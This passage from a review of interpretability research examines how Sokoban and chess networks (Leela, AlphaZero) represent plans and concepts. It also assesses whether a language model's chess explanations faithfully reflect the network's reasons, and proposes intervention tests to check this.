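In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the agent's plan without a probe. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, so there are 96 channels in total. Twenty channels each represent box movement in one direction. If a "right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Ten channels do the same for the agent's own movement, and 29 combine several directions.

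The weights that connect the channels show how the network builds a route:

1. The boxes and targets in the picture activate squares next to them.
2. Each pass through the network extends the active stretch, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so that another route can emerge.
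4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, they suppress each other until the stronger one wins.
5. A further group of channels turns the winning direction into the agent's next action.

The agent has thus learned part of a model of the game without being given one. To test their labels for the channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold routes, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route channels. When the researchers edited the movement channels directly, the agent took a different action that they had chosen 88.1% of the time. They think probes do less well because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

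According to the researchers, the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route connects the box to the target first. They used this to make the agent take a longer one. The channels don't record length, so it would be wrong to say the agent compares the routes' lengths, though most viewers would find that description obvious.

The account is still incomplete. The researchers found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels, and most of the detailed analysis covers one network, although they found similar mechanisms in four others. It is also unclear whether the agent's planning is a kind of search. Bush and colleagues compare it to searching from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network gives each plan a value and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. In their 2025 study, they suggest that the activity along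 a route works somewhat like a value. The evidence therefore supports saying that the agent forms routes for the boxes and follows them, but not that it weighs up complete solutions.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs such as Leela Chess Zero combine a network with a search program that tries out continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network looks ahead without the search program. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't.

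In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied its activity for one square, and pasted this into a run on the original position. In layer 10, pasting in the activity for the square of White's second move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among the squares without an obvious role averaged only 0.55, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

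Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carries information from the square of the second move back to that of the first. Setting the number for this connection to zero had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 in the same part of the network. A probe could read White's second move from Leela's network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network. All this evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they probably require look-ahead, so it doesn't show how Leela chooses its moves in quiet positions.

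*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves. The fourth move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe could decode it only slightly better than from an untrained network. How much later moves mattered depended on the type of position, for example on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The network also seems to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to another. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching showed no separate direct effect for them, so it is less certain that the network uses this information.

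An agent can also represent a plan internally but play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if the network stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked mostly as usual in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But the last layers increasingly favour safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela played a quiet move instead.

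To test whether caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity late in the network so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 it had solved before. Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward sacrifices more often than ordinary games do, so a bolder player would probably do better at them anyway.

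When Leela makes a mistake, its network has often represented a winning sacrifice, but Leela plays a safer move. Nobody could have learned this from its moves alone. It would therefore be wrong to say that Leela overlooks the sacrifice, or that it looks ahead and plays the best line it finds.

### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

A plan applies to one position, but a strategy has to cover many, so some researchers have looked for concepts, which are patterns of activity that recur in different positions. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) describes probes that found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have.

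When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search produces a preferred continuation and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* that separates the two:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity after *t* moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is its activity after *t* moves of a rejected one. Among the lists that satisfy the inequality, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (A list of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so in practice the method presumably requires some minimum difference.) The chosen list represents something that is more present in the lines AlphaZero prefers. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

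The researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They then filtered the concepts in two ways:

- A concept had to be teachable. The researchers collected positions that fitted it and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on the final version's choices in some of them. They tested this student on the rest and compared it with a student trained on random positions. The student also had to begin by agreeing with AlphaZero less than 20% of the time, and this requirement alone removed 97.6% of the concepts.
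- A concept had to be new. The researchers tried to rebuild it from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's games and from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts from examples. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried some puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

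| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. This is in effect a simulation test that gives people examples instead of a description. It is encouraging that people can learn from so few examples, though these were some of the best players in the world. The study's weakness is that it had no control group studying unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have just started to look for stranger moves, and that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty.

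None of this produced a strategy in words. The method outputs a list of weights and a set of example positions, so there was no description to give the players. They commented mostly on single moves. One explained that a quiet queen move stops a knight from reaching e4 and protects f4.

The researchers tried to describe the concept behind that puzzle. In another example of the same concept, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen later. The researchers describe the shared idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many strong moves, and they accept that it isn't clear exactly what the examples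 have in common. They also point out that words already have ideas attached to them, so a new concept may need a new word.

The examples therefore seem to contain something that the description leaves out. A concept may also correspond to no single human idea. The teaching tests show that something in the examples can be learned, but not that AlphaZero relies on the concept when it chooses a move. Showing this would require an intervention like the ones in Sokoban.

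### Language models connected to a chess network

If a language model could read a chess network's activity, it might be able to put the network's reasons into words. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* mentions an early attempt by Jaechang Kim and colleagues (2025), who combined concepts extracted from a chess engine with a language model to write commentary. Their system comments on a move that someone gives it, so the engine may not have chosen that move. Even if it did, it may have represented a concept without using it to choose the move.

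QUEEN, the system that *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* introduces, chooses the move as well as explaining it. It joins a Leela network with 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion. Sixteen new connections let successive layers of the language model draw on successive layers of Leela's activity. The training had three stages:

1. The researchers froze both networks and trained the connections on questions with known answers, such as which piece is on a square or which captures are possible. Later questions were about the position after up to eight more moves. The system ended up answering between 96% and almost 100% of test questions correctly, depending on the type.
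2. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations of 15,000 positions to teach the system the format. The researchers removed those that recommended illegal or bad moves, which left about 8,600.
3. In each of seven rounds, the system named three promising moves in a position and explained the three positions that followed. Another language model merged these texts into one explanation of the original position. If Stockfish judged the new main line to be better than the old one, the explanation became training material for the next round.

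QUEEN's estimated Elo, the usual rating for chess players, rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one dip. The median grandmaster is rated 2730, and the best general language model in the comparison reached 2201. The final estimate is based on 32 games.

A rating measures the quality of the moves, not of the reasons given for them. Another version of the model was first trained on explanations from templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation rules. After three rounds it was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version. Texts from very different sources can therefore lead to similar playing strength, so we can't tell from playing strength which text gives the right reasons.

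The puzzle test has the same limitation. On tactical puzzles, 68.8% of the lines of play that QUEEN predicted contained no mistake by Stockfish's standard, slightly more than for any other model. This shows that QUEEN can predict sound play from a position, but Leela may have chosen the same move for some other reason.

GPT-5.6 Sol rated the explanations' coherence from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 4.45 for fluency and 3.51 for its choice of variations, but only 2.76 for its use of chess ideas, a score that also depends on avoiding false statements. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to Stockfish's analysis, and none of its rating criteria involved Leela's activity.

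Two further experiments bear more directly on Leela's reasons. When the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces as the language model's input, the share of tactical puzzles with a sound first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. QUEEN evidently depends on information from Leela, but removing the whole network can't show which parts of its activity a sentence reflects, or whether those parts decided Leela's move.

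In the other experiment, the researchers selected 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, which the researchers present as evidence that it doesn't just copy Leela's move and invent a reason for it. The result is also a reason not to treat the explanations as Leela's own, because where the two disagree, QUEEN is justifying a move that Leela would not have played. QUEEN's explanations are best read as a strong player's advice on the position, since no published test shows that they describe Leela's reasoning.

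### Checking a written strategy against the network

Recorded moves can't confirm the claim "The Sokoban agent chooses a target for each box before it pushes the first one," because an agent that chose each target at the last moment might push the boxes to the same places. Researchers with access to the network could read the routes from it before the first push and check that each box has one. They could then replace one route, such as the third box's, with a route to a different target. If the agent pushed the first two boxes as before and then followed the new route, the claim would have strong support. If the routes for later boxes were missing, or changing them made no difference, there would be reason to doubt the claim. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network.

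A similar test could show whether QUEEN's text reflects what Leela uses to choose its moves. In the puzzle with the knight and the rook, researchers could block the information about the rook's checkmate inside Leela. If Leela then dropped the knight move but QUEEN's text still gave the checkmate as the reason for that move, the text would not describe what drives Leela's choice. The puzzles in which Leela finds a sacrifice and rejects it would also be a good test, because a faithful text would have to mention the rejected sacrifice and the preference for safety as well as argue for the best move.

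Looking inside the network isn't always worth the trouble. Moving the coin, for example, is a much easier way to find out whether the CoinRun agent is pursuing it. Internal evidence is most useful for claims about plans, since two agents with different plans may react the same way to every change researchers think to make to the game.

These experiments take little computing. Jenner and colleagues needed about a day on a fast graphics processor for all their experiments, and Cruz needed two days on an ordinary consumer card. Most of the effort is skilled work. Someone with access to the network's weights has to guess what the plan might consist of and design edits that change the plan without breaking the network. Researchers inspected every channel of the Sokoban network by hand, but that network has only 1.29 million parameters, while Leela's has about 109 million. Both networks also keep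 separate activity for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for a move. Many game-playing networks compress the whole screen into one list of numbers, and finding a plan there would probably take much longer.
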